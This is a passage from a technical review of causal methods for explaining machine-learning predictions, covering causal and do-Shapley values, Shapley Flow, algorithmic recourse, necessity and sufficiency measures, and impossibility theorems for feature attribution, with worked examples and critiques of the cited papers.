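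They also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in expected output when the model receives the feature's value and the absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution changes as a result. Marginal scores contain only direct parts.

In the coin example, X1 and X2 always match, the model is f = X1, and the input is (1, 1). The marginal rule gave scores of (0.5, 0) and the conditional rule (0.25, 0.25). With a causal graph, the scores depend on why the coins match:

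| Why the coins match | Asymmetric scores | Causal scores |
|---|---|---|
| X1 affects X2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| X2 affects X1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| A hidden cause sets both | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |

The causal scores depend on what happens when someone sets only X2 to 1. If X2 affects X1, then X1 becomes 1 too, and the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. X2 contributes 0.5 when it enters first and nothing when it enters second, so its score is 0.25, all of it indirect. In the other two cases, setting X2 doesn't change X1, so its score is 0.

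If X2 affects X1, the asymmetric method requires X2 to enter first, so X2 gets all the credit. If a hidden cause sets both coins, the method allows either order, and the conditional rule splits the credit equally. X2 then scores 0.25, although turning it over would not change the prediction. Heskes and colleagues count this as an error, which is fair because the method was supposed to use causal knowledge.

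All three rows describe the same data. The coins match on every flip whatever connects them, so recording more flips can't show which row is right.

Heskes and colleagues also explained a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., assuming that the season affects the weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to the season, and the causal scores divided the credit between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, but they didn't test whether other people do.

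Asymmetric scores can also change sharply when the user adds an arrow with zero effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent coins, X1 and X2, shows 1. When the output is 1, each coin scores 0.25. If the user adds a zero-effect arrow from X1 to X2, the asymmetric scores become 0 for X1 and 0.5 for X2, while the causal scores stay at 0.25.

Causal Shapley values don't require a complete graph either. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and specifies whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from the features affecting one another. The R and Python package *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from such information. In the two-coin example, giving this information means choosing a row of the table.

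### Credit for arrows

Suppose a button sets X2, which sets X1, and the analyst adds the button to the list of features. The causal scores for X1 and X2 fall from 0.25 to 0.167 because three features now share the same 0.5, even though the model and the two coins have not changed. Basu notes a similar change when an analyst adds the parents' genes to a graph that already contains the patient's.

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to this sharing of credit along a causal chain. Their method gives credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. If X2 sets X1, the arrow from X2 to X1 gets 0.5, and so does the arrow from X1 to the output. Including the button adds another arrow with 0.5 and doesn't change the others. These numbers shouldn't be added up, because they are the same credit at successive points on one route.

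The method compares the input with another case, such as a typical patient, and starts with every feature set to that other case's value. It then follows the routes from the first causes to the output, updating the features along the way. Whenever the output changes, every arrow on the current route gets credit for the change. Each arrow's final score is its average credit over the possible orders of the routes.

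Wang and colleagues again explain the model's output, but they let the user decide where in the causal graph the "model" begins. The arrows crossing that boundary carry the marginal scores if it is drawn just before the original model, and the asymmetric scores if it is drawn just after the first causes. On this view, the two kinds of score describe different sections of one system, and Shapley Flow reports them together.

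Wang and colleagues applied Shapley Flow to a model that predicts survival, trained on 18 measurements from 9,932 people in a US nutrition survey. In one comparison, they explained the prediction for a 40-year-old relative to a 35-year-old. The marginal rule gave age a score of +0.10 and the asymmetric method gave +0.16, both meaning higher risk. The conditional rule gave −0.26, as if being five years older lowered risk. The person's magnesium level had suggested an age above 40, so adding the true age lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow also showed that part of age's influence went through blood pressure.

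For linear models, Shapley Flow recovered both direct and indirect effects without error, while each of the other methods got at least one kind wrong. But Wang and colleagues calculated the true effects from their own graph, so this comparison tests the algorithm but not whether the graph is correct. They drew the graph from what they call their "limited understanding" and describe it as an oversimplification, especially for the links between race and blood measurements.

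### Scoring causes of the real outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values, which replace the model's output with the real outcome Y:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

Do-Shapley values describe what causes the outcome in the world. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, prove that a feature scores zero if it is neither a direct nor an indirect cause of the outcome, Y. Suppose X2 determines both X1 and Y. A model that uses only X1 can then predict Y perfectly, and its causal Shapley values are 0.25 for each feature. The do-Shapley values are 0 for X1 and 0.5 for X2, because changing X1 would not affect Y.

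In the invented flu population, the right graph corrects the sign of the vaccine's attribution. The average risk of flu there is 7.4%, and a frail, vaccinated person has a risk of 10%. If a model predicts these risks perfectly, the conditional rule splits the 2.6-point difference into +2.2 for frailty and +0.4 for vaccination. The vaccine looks harmful because most vaccinated people are frail. With arrows from frailty to both vaccination and flu, the do-Shapley values are +3.8 for frailty and −1.2 for vaccination.

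The vaccine's score now has the right sign, but it doesn't match the size of the vaccine's effect, which is to lower a frail person's risk by 10 points. The score compares this person with a population in which half are already vaccinated, including 90% of the frail. A doctor who read −1.2 as the benefit of vaccinating a frail patient would greatly underestimate that benefit.

The scores also explain an expected outcome rather than what happened to a particular person. Parafita and colleagues point out that the scores don't generally add up to the difference between that person's actual outcome and the average. Explaining the actual outcome would require a counterfactual version of the method. Under some extra assumptions, the part of the difference that the scores leave out can be attributed to noise, but that doesn't explain much.

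The method of Jung and colleagues can require a separate formula for each of the 2^d subsets of the d features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of how all the variables arise and simulate the interventions in it. In a test with 100 features and 1,000 random orderings, explaining one case took 21 minutes. The data and the graph must also contain enough information to determine every effect. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), checking the features one at a time is enough to confirm that they do.

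Other measures also explain a real quantity. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that credits each variable only with the information it adds to what it inherits from its causes.

### A harmful feature that looks protective

In diagnosis, do-Shapley values are of little use. Symptoms are effects of a disease, so they all score zero. *cc-Shapley* offers an alternative that sets the other features by intervention but only observes the one it is scoring. The contribution of feature X_j, when the features in S are already set, is

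$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

One of the paper's tests simulates diabetes with three features: body mass index (BMI), a blood glucose reading and average blood sugar. People with a high BMI have diabetes more often, yet a high BMI gets a negative ordinary Shapley value, as though it protected them.

BMI and diabetes both raise glucose. This makes glucose a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and comparing people who have the same value of a collider can create a misleading association between its causes. If two people have the same high glucose reading but only one has a high BMI, the BMI accounts for some of that person's reading, so that person is less likely to have diabetes. Setting glucose from outside removes this effect, because the reading then no longer depends on BMI or diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of a high BMI is positive.

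*cc-Shapley* also reports a test on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each, with causal graphs found by an algorithm. When a second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient a lot, but intervening on it barely changed the coefficient. In real data on eight proteins, high levels of the protein PKC were associated with slightly higher levels of the target protein. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so this shows only that the new scores agree better with each protein's individual association with the target.

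The method removes bias caused by colliders but not bias caused by confounders. For the frail, vaccinated person in the flu example, cc-Shapley gives vaccination a score of +0.4, as the conditional rule does. When vaccination enters first, it is evidence of frailty and contributes +1.8. When it enters after frailty, it contributes −1, and the average is +0.4. A positive score therefore means that a feature is evidence for the outcome, not that changing the feature would change the outcome.

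### Learning the graph

Frye and colleagues write that a full causal model is "exceedingly rare" in machine learning, where datasets can have thousands of features. Algorithms can look for a causal graph in the data, but Frye and colleagues add that these algorithms vary widely in performance.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent once some set of others is known, then uses colliders to work out the direction of some of the remaining lines. With only two coins, there are no colliders, so PC can't determine which coin affects the other.

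In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) list the assumptions behind causal discovery algorithms. Once a variable's direct causes are known, it must be independent of everything except its effects. The independences in the data must also match the graph, which fails if, say, a drug's benefit exactly cancels a side effect. Many algorithms, including PC, also assume that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones, which is implausible for a loan form or a hospital record.

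Salgado and colleagues derived a causal graph from data on 891 *Titanic* passengers. In the graph, sex, ticket class and age were the main causes of survival. In support, they note that the same three features had the highest SHAP scores. This is weak evidence for a causal graph, because the features would predict survival about equally well if some of the arrows pointed the other way.

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the search for a graph part of the attribution method. It runs the PC algorithm to find the graph, estimates the strength of each arrow, and samples values for absent features according to the graph. It then multiplies each feature's score by that feature's share of the total estimated effect on the real outcome, and rescales the scores to sum to the prediction.

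In one artificial dataset, smoking and stress increase both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, while coffee has no effect on cancer. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee an average score of 1.95, against 3.24 for smoking. Causal SHAP gave coffee zero. Ng and colleagues compared the scores for smoking and stress with those from a model trained without coffee, and reported an error of 0.017 for Causal SHAP and 1.64 for the next best method. They call these root-mean-square errors, but the numbers in their table are sums of squared errors. The actual root-mean-square errors are 0.09 and 0.90, so the improvement is still large.

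Causal SHAP's gains on real data were tiny. Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well the model then predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP had an AUC of 0.8594, and a version of the conditional rule that needs no graph had 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP had 0.6271 and ordinary SHAP had 0.6263. Both differences were under 0.001, while the standard deviation over five runs was about 0.02. Features that predict well also score highly on this test whether or not they are causes, so larger gains would still have shown little about causality.

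Causal SHAP's scores can also misrepresent the model. Coffee scores zero because the graph has no path from coffee to cancer, so even if a model used only the coffee column, coffee would score zero and the other features would share the credit. Because the scores sum to the model's prediction, a reader could easily take them as a description of the model and miss its reliance on coffee, which is the kind of mistake an auditor is looking for.

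### Thousands of genes

Shapley values require a lot of computation when there are many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal graph to integrated gradients, which requires less. The method trains a second model to predict each feature from its direct causes. It then splits the feature's change from its baseline value into the part its causes predict and the rest, and credits the predicted part to the causes. If X2 fully determines X1, X2 gets all the credit in the model f = X1.

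Michiels and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they could calculate how the model's output would respond to an intervention on each feature. Among features with no causes of their own, the ranking by causal integrated gradients matched the ranking by true effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well but took hours rather than minutes. Both methods used the true functions connecting the features, which nobody would have in practice.

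Michiels and colleagues also used real data on immune cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. A neural network learned to recognise the exposed cells, and the causal graph came from a database of known gene regulation. Their method was better than two standard methods at ranking the regulatory genes that respond to interferon above other genes, but worse at finding the genes whose activity changed most. A method that passes credit up the graph will tend to favour regulators, so the first comparison suited it. But biologists often want to find regulators, and the method's scores varied between cells in ways that the graph alone couldn't explain.

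Adding false arrows to the causal graph did almost no harm, but removing or reversing true ones made the results worse. An analyst who is unsure whether one gene affects another might therefore do better to include the arrow, as long as its direction is clear. Hidden confounders remain a problem, because the method counts their influence as a direct effect of the feature.

### A correct graph and a model that isn't causal

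Wang and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that nobody knows the graph. Methods without a graph also make causal assumptions (the marginal rule amounts to a graph with no arrows between the features), and Shapley Flow makes such assumptions explicit. People can dispute an arrow they can see, and an analyst can try several plausible graphs and report how much the scores change. For the two coins, the causal score of X2 would range from 0 to 0.25.

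Even the right graph of the features does not make the model's function causal. In the breakfast example from *cc-Shapley*, carbohydrates raise a patient's glucose reading but have no effect on diabetes. By the paper's formula, a reading of 125 means about a 47% chance of diabetes if the patient's carbohydrate intake was 40, but only 3% if it was 60, so a good model has to predict a lower chance for the larger breakfast at the same reading. *cc-Shapley* reports that causal Shapley values, calculated with the true graph, still give carbohydrates a negative score.

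Asymmetric values avoid this mistake if the model is accurate. Carbohydrates always enter before glucose, and on their own they don't help predict diabetes, so they score zero. But both methods give a high glucose reading a positive score, because the model responds to it. A drug that lowered the reading would lower the predicted risk, but the patient would still have diabetes.

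## Causal explanations that do not score features

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has a job and also has either savings or a guarantor. An applicant with all three gets the loan. If all eight combinations of these facts are equally common, the marginal rule gives her job a Shapley value of 0.46, and her savings and her guarantor 0.08 each. The scores are correct, but nobody could tell from them that she would still have got the loan if she had lacked either savings or a guarantor, but not if she had lacked both.

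Some researchers conclude that a causal explanation shouldn't be a list of scores. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, follow the philosopher James Woodward, for whom an explanation answers questions about what would have been different if something had changed. They add that such explanations run in one direction. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, even though either is enough to calculate the other.

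### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by the smallest change to the input that would have reversed it. If h is the model's decision and x₀ is the applicant's form, the explanation is

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\ \text{dist}(x, x_0) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x) \neq h(x_0).$$

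A lender might tell a refused applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This explanation comes from querying the model directly, so it needs no surrogate model, and anyone with access to the original model can check it.

These "counterfactual explanations" only compare two inputs and leave open how anyone would get from one to the other. They are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, in which everything that depends on the altered fact changes too. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their explanations "do not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world". Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, prefer to call them "contrastive". Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, also find the usual name confusing, since researchers apply it to any input with a different outcome.

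The name is easier to defend for claims about the software, where changing one field leaves the others unchanged, than when the applicant takes the explanation as advice.

### Recourse

Recourse is an action that a person can take to get a better decision. In a simplified version of an example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, a lender approves anyone whose salary and savings add up to at least $100,000. Each applicant's savings equal half their salary plus an amount that differs from person to person. One applicant has a salary of $40,000 and a personal amount of $10,000, so her savings are $30,000 and her total is $70,000.

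If she changes only the salary entry, she has to raise it by 3. But a real rise of 2 is enough, because her savings go up as well. Her salary becomes 6, her savings become 4, and the total is 10. A lender who passed on the counterfactual explanation would be asking for a rise 50% larger than she needs.

The calculation uses three steps from Pearl. Abduction works out what is particular to this applicant. Subtracting half her salary from her savings of 3 leaves 1. Action sets her salary to 6. Prediction then recalculates whatever depends on salary while keeping her personal amount at 1. Karimi and colleagues search for the least demanding action that gets a person approved when its effects are calculated this way.

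Advice taken from a counterfactual explanation can also fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that a rice field at a higher altitude would produce a better harvest if nothing else changed. If the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving the field uphill may not improve the predicted harvest. Karimi and colleagues prove that such advice always works if the features don't affect one another, which is rarely true of the features in a loan application.

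They also tested their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as risky, the counterfactual explanation amounted to advice to wait six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Among 50 rejected people, the actions recommended by the counterfactual method required more effort on average than those recommended by the causal method, by 39% when the model was a logistic regression and 65% when it was a decision tree.

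Nobody carried out these recommendations, though. Karimi and colleagues drew the causal graph themselves, fitted its equations to the data, and used those equations to work out what each action would achieve. The test shows how much effort a person could save if the equations were right.

A causal graph alone wouldn't be enough for an exact recommendation. Suppose savings equal a fifth of salary plus a personal amount, 2.2 for this applicant. Her savings are still 3 and the arrow still runs from salary to savings, but a salary rise of 2 now brings her total only to 9.4, so she needs a rise of 2.5. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, and a method that uses only the graph to find actions that will probably work. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) likewise concludes that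 explaining a decision and recommending an action require different levels of causal knowledge.

Even perfect recourse only shows an applicant how to get approved. The calculation includes a claim about the world, that savings will rise with salary, but its last step depends on the lender's rule. An applicant who follows the advice may be no more likely to repay, like Lipton's borrowers who raised their credit limits. Rudin thinks that in a well-designed system, improving one's credit score would mean becoming more creditworthy, but a recourse method works with whatever system the lender already has.

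### Rudin's objection

Some companies like counterfactual explanations because they can give an applicant useful information while keeping the model secret. Rudin doubts that such explanations are good enough for important decisions. Usually any of several changes would reverse a decision, and the applicant should hear about the one that is easiest for her. One person may find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and save more, and another to get a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender doesn't know which change is easiest for a given applicant, and finding out is difficult. The applicant may not know either, since a raise can turn out to be harder to get than she expected.

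In the salary example, adding 3 to the salary entry and adding 3 to the savings entry are equally small changes in dollars, but earning another $30,000 every year is very different from saving $30,000 once.

The objection also applies to causal recourse. Karimi and colleagues measure how hard a change is by dividing it by the feature's range, so a year of waiting counts the same for everyone. They do distinguish features nobody can change, such as race, from features people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score. Without such restrictions, even a causal method can give useless advice. When Watson and colleagues applied a made-up causal model to a 23-year-old man's loan application, the options included turning 24 and becoming female.

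A lender could avoid much of the problem by publishing the rule. An applicant who knew that salary plus savings must reach 10 could weigh the options herself, and she probably knows better than the lender how much of a raise she would save. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, though publishing a rule with 200 terms wouldn't help applicants.

### Necessary and sufficient facts

Another way to explain a decision is to name the facts that caused it. Researchers call this actual causation, because it concerns one event that happened rather than the average effect of a variable. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different without a given fact. The applicant's job passes this test because the model would have refused her without it, but her savings fail because she also had a guarantor, so the model would have approved her anyway.

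The computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed a more flexible definition. In the version that Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The facts and the outcome all occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set passes the second test.

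On this definition, the savings and the guarantor are together an actual cause of the approval. The option of holding other variables fixed matters when one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the simple test. But Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, and with that held fixed, the bottle would have survived without her throw.

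A cause in this sense may not be a good explanation, so Halpern also requires sufficiency. An explanation is a minimal set of facts that would produce the outcome in every situation under consideration. Whenever the facts and the outcome occur together, at least one of the facts must also belong to an actual cause. The applicant's approval has two explanations, "a job and savings" and "a job and a guarantor".

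Few real models allow such clean explanations, so researchers use degrees. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define two:

- Necessity, α, is the share of cases with both the facts and the outcome in which the facts caused the outcome. For counterfactual explanations, they count how often changing those facts alone would reverse it.
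- Sufficiency, β, is the probability of the outcome when someone sets the facts to their given values and everything else varies.

For the loan model, with all eight combinations equally common, the figures are:

| Facts | Necessity | Sufficiency | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Job and savings | 1 | 1 | 0.54 (sum) |

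The last row shows that a job and savings together guarantee approval, which their combined Shapley value of 0.54 doesn't show. Watson and colleagues explain that SHAP's value function v(S) measures how sufficient the features in S are, and a feature's Shapley value averages how much adding it to many different sets increases their sufficiency. They think people would learn more from seeing which sets are sufficient.

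Watson and colleagues' method, LENS, looks for the smallest sets of facts whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. In one test, a neural network had misclassified the words "read book forget movie" as a positive review. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive classification, and that replacing any one of the three would reverse it. At every set size, the sets LENS found were also more sufficient than SHAP's top features, as expected, because LENS searches all the sets for the most sufficient ones. The search becomes impractical with many features, so Watson and colleagues suggest grouping features into a few meaningful parts.

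### Are highly ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Mothilal and colleagues tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. To measure necessity, they used a search program to change only one feature and recorded how often this could reverse the model's decision. On German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed nearly every decision. To measure sufficiency, they fixed one top feature and used the program to change all the others. On two of the three datasets, the program could almost always reverse the decision, so the sufficiency of the top features was close to zero.

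These results are a useful warning against reading "most important" as "decisive", but they are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they look. There were 17 features outside the top three, and changing all of them at once will usually do more than changing one. The sufficiency test is also strict, because a feature fails if the program can find any combination of the others that reverses the decision. The applicant's job would fail it, though it matters more than anything else on her form. Still, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many post-hoc methods don't reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

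The choice of method mattered more in a hospital model that used more than 200 features to predict whether a patient would be admitted. The highest-ranked features were demographic under SHAP, the patient's main complaint under LIME, and the triage data under a method based on counterfactual explanations.

Chockler and Halpern object that Mothilal and colleagues changed Halpern's definition. Mothilal and colleagues require some part of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself, while Halpern lets that part be a cause in combination with facts outside the explanation. Suppose any one of three voters can elect a candidate, and all three vote for her. Each vote is an explanation on Halpern's definition, but on the altered one only all three votes together count as an explanation. Similarly, a classifier may be able to recognise a cat in a picture from its ears and nose alone, or from its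 tail and hind paws alone. It would be odd to accept only an explanation that listed every part.

Halpern's definition also depends on which situations the user considers. If a healthy scan is compared with scans of the general population, almost any pixel in it is "sufficient" for a verdict of "no tumour", because brain tumours are so rare. Chockler and Halpern recommend comparing it with scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour. This is sensible, but it means that measures of necessity and sufficiency, like Shapley values, depend on the choice of comparison cases.

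### A causal graph that includes the prediction

Pixels are poor features for explaining an image model, because changing one rarely affects a prediction and a doctor wants to know about things like fluid in the lung. Sani and colleagues therefore explain the model using features that people recognise, which someone has recorded for each image. They add the model's prediction as another variable and search for a causal graph connecting all the variables.

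The difficulty is that people will usually have left out some features that matter, and a missing feature can be a confounder. Sani and colleagues use an algorithm called FCI, which resembles the PC algorithm but allows for hidden common causes. They tell it only that the prediction can't affect what is in the image. FCI can return three kinds of link between a feature and the prediction:

- An arrow into the prediction means that the feature is a cause of it.
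- A double-headed arrow means that the two are associated only through a hidden common cause.
- An arrow that starts with a circle means that the feature may be a cause, but FCI can't rule out a hidden one.

Sani and colleagues simulated pictures containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, and built a classifier that used only the bars. Triangles were more common in pictures with horizontal bars, so they were associated with the prediction without affecting it. Sani and colleagues then removed horizontal bars from the list of features, as if nobody had recorded them. FCI still identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction. It joined triangles to the prediction with a double-headed arrow, which correctly indicated that triangles were not a cause and that something important was missing from the list.

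They also trained a network to sort photographs of birds into nine groups, which it did with 87% accuracy, and ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data with 26 features. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape came up most consistently as possible causes of the prediction. LIME and SHAP could only highlight parts of the picture, and a highlighted wing doesn't show whether the network responds to its shape, pattern or colour. But LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions, while FCI's graph describes the network's behaviour in general.

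A third experiment, on chest x-rays, is less convincing. FCI picked out three lung abnormalities as likely causes of a network's pneumonia predictions, and Sani and colleagues found it reassuring that all three are clinically relevant. But a network can respond to medically irrelevant features, so clinical relevance doesn't confirm that this one used the abnormalities. The experiment also used only 240 images. The 120 without pneumonia came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so the abnormalities could appear only in the pneumonia group, and that alone would associate them with the predictions.

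The simulation is better evidence because the right answer is known. With real images, the best check would be to alter the feature, for example by editing the wing pattern in a photograph, and rerun the network. Sani and colleagues agree that simulated interventions may be more informative where they are possible. Their method is most useful when nobody can produce realistic edits.

### Karimi's theorems

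In a 2026 position paper, Karimi argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". On this view, researchers disagree about explanations because they haven't agreed on what would make one correct. Karimi's standard is the true causal model of the system being explained, including its graph, its equations and the distribution of the unobserved influences.

Karimi sorts the field's questions into six. Two are about what explains the distribution of the data and which factors produced them. Two are about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal parts work. The last two are about why the model made a decision and why a different input would have led to a different one. Karimi gives a theorem that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six if there are no causal loops or hidden confounders. Karimi also gives a theorem that the true causal model is necessary,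 because any other model will get at least one of the six wrong.

Both theorems follow almost directly from their definitions and assumptions. Karimi defines an answer as accurate and complete if it "coincides exactly" with what the true causal model predicts, so the true model's answers are correct by definition. For necessity, Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Any model other than the true one must therefore differ from it on at least one answer, and that answer is wrong by definition.

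Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers can rarely obtain but always try to approximate. The comparison is only partly successful, because Karimi's standard of correctness already refers to the true causal model. By contrast, the definition of a classifier's error rate does not refer to the optimal classifier, so it is informative to prove which classifier has the lowest rate.

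The necessity theorem is also weaker than its name suggests. It shows that a wrong causal model can't answer all six questions, but someone may need an answer to only one. In the salary example, savings might rise by half of any raise or by a fifth. These are different causal models, and they lead to different advice about how large a raise the applicant needs. Under both, though, entering a salary of 7 into the lender's model with nothing else changed gets her approved, and the lender can learn this just by running that model.

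Karimi's proof about how a model turns inputs into outputs seems to confuse that question with how X affects Y in the world. Karimi starts with a model f, then considers someone who estimates P(Y | X) from observational data and runs into confounding and reverse causation. These problems make it hard to learn how X affects Y, but they don't stop anyone from finding out what f does, as Janzing and colleagues had already argued.

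One could reply that the network itself is the true causal model for this question. Karimi treats a network's layers as variables in a causal model, and researchers test explanations by intervening on a network's internal parts. But then the network's owner already has the true model and still wants an explanation. Karimi acknowledges that people can't comprehend billions of low-level parts and need simpler, higher-level variables. So a complete causal model may be enough to give correct answers but not enough to give an explanation that anyone can understand.

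A weaker version of Karimi's thesis still holds. Predicting how a change would affect a system requires causal knowledge of that system. If the system is the model, access to the software can provide that knowledge. Recourse also requires knowing how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. Karimi admits that learning such causal knowledge from data may be as hard as the original problem, and recommends approximate causal models that people can correct as they use them.

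### Explanations without causal claims

Watson and colleagues don't want to limit explanation to causes. They reject Galhotra and colleagues' claim that non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency are "incorrect and misleading", since people routinely use these ideas in logic and probability. They measure how necessary a fact is for an outcome by the share of cases with that outcome in which the fact was present. In the loan model, two-thirds of approved applicants have savings, which a regulator might want to know without asking what would happen if anyone's savings changed. But Watson and colleagues agree that people who plan to act on the world can't ignore the causal relations between features.

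In the position paper, Karimi also concedes that non-causal explanations such as feature importance scores and saliency maps may be enough when the aim is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia model.

Readers may supply a causal meaning themselves. In slides on their work, Watson and colleagues ask how far a university degree is necessary for a loan. The lender approves 5 of 50 applicants with degrees and 10 of 50 without. By their measure the necessity of a degree is one-third, because 5 of the 15 approved applicants have one. If necessity instead means the share of applicants without degrees whom the lender refuses, it is four-fifths. The second figure makes a degree sound valuable, even though the lender refuses nine-tenths of applicants with one.

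## Whether attributions predict the effect of changing a model

Plumb and colleagues tested explanations by changing a model's inputs, but those explanations were surrogate models, whose coefficients predict the effect of a small change. SHAP and integrated gradients scores don't explicitly predict that effect, though people often interpret them as if they did.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that reading these scores can be no more reliable than guessing. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

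- A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over a set of baseline cases.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, some baseline cases must have values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the second condition.

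Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when a feature goes up a little, and she picks a rule for turning the scores into an answer. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule by its chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, and its chance of being right on the falling model where it does worst. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, while always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%. The theorem shows that the two chances never add up to more than 100%, whatever rule she picks.

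Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant a 50% chance of repayment, and near her present income that chance rises by 1 percentage point for every extra $1,000. By linearity and completeness, the other features score zero, and income gets the whole difference between 50% and the average prediction in the baseline. If the model's predictions are changed only for people who earn much more or much less than she does, that average can become 20%, 50% or 80%. Income's score is then +30, 0 or −30, although the model still responds the same way to small changes in her income. A model whose predictions fall as income rises near her level can have the same three scores, so a user can't tell from the score whether a small increase in her income would raise or lower the prediction.

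A score of zero also does not show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a criterion had no effect on the survival comparison. But a criterion that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can also average out to about zero.

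In the income example, −30 is still correct as a comparison with the average prediction. The error comes from using it to predict the effect of a small raise.

A guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard, and the scores might be more reliable for the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to show that the problem is common, not just possible. They consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, and report that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. If n = 2 and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when a is above 4. Their signs therefore disagree 31% of the time. However, the result seems to need baseline values that average about zero, a condition the proposition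 does not state. If n is still 2 but the only baseline value is 0.8, the signs disagree 2% of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it. Then they tried to predict this result by checking whether the feature's score was above some threshold. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the predictions were close to random guessing in almost every test.

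That rule would work poorly even for a linear model whose output rises with income, because SHAP still gives income a negative score for anyone who earns less than average. Dividing the score by the difference between the person's income and the average would recover the slope exactly. The experiment therefore shows that a common way of reading the scores is unreliable. It doesn't show how much a better reading could recover from real networks, though the theorem shows that no reading is guaranteed to work.

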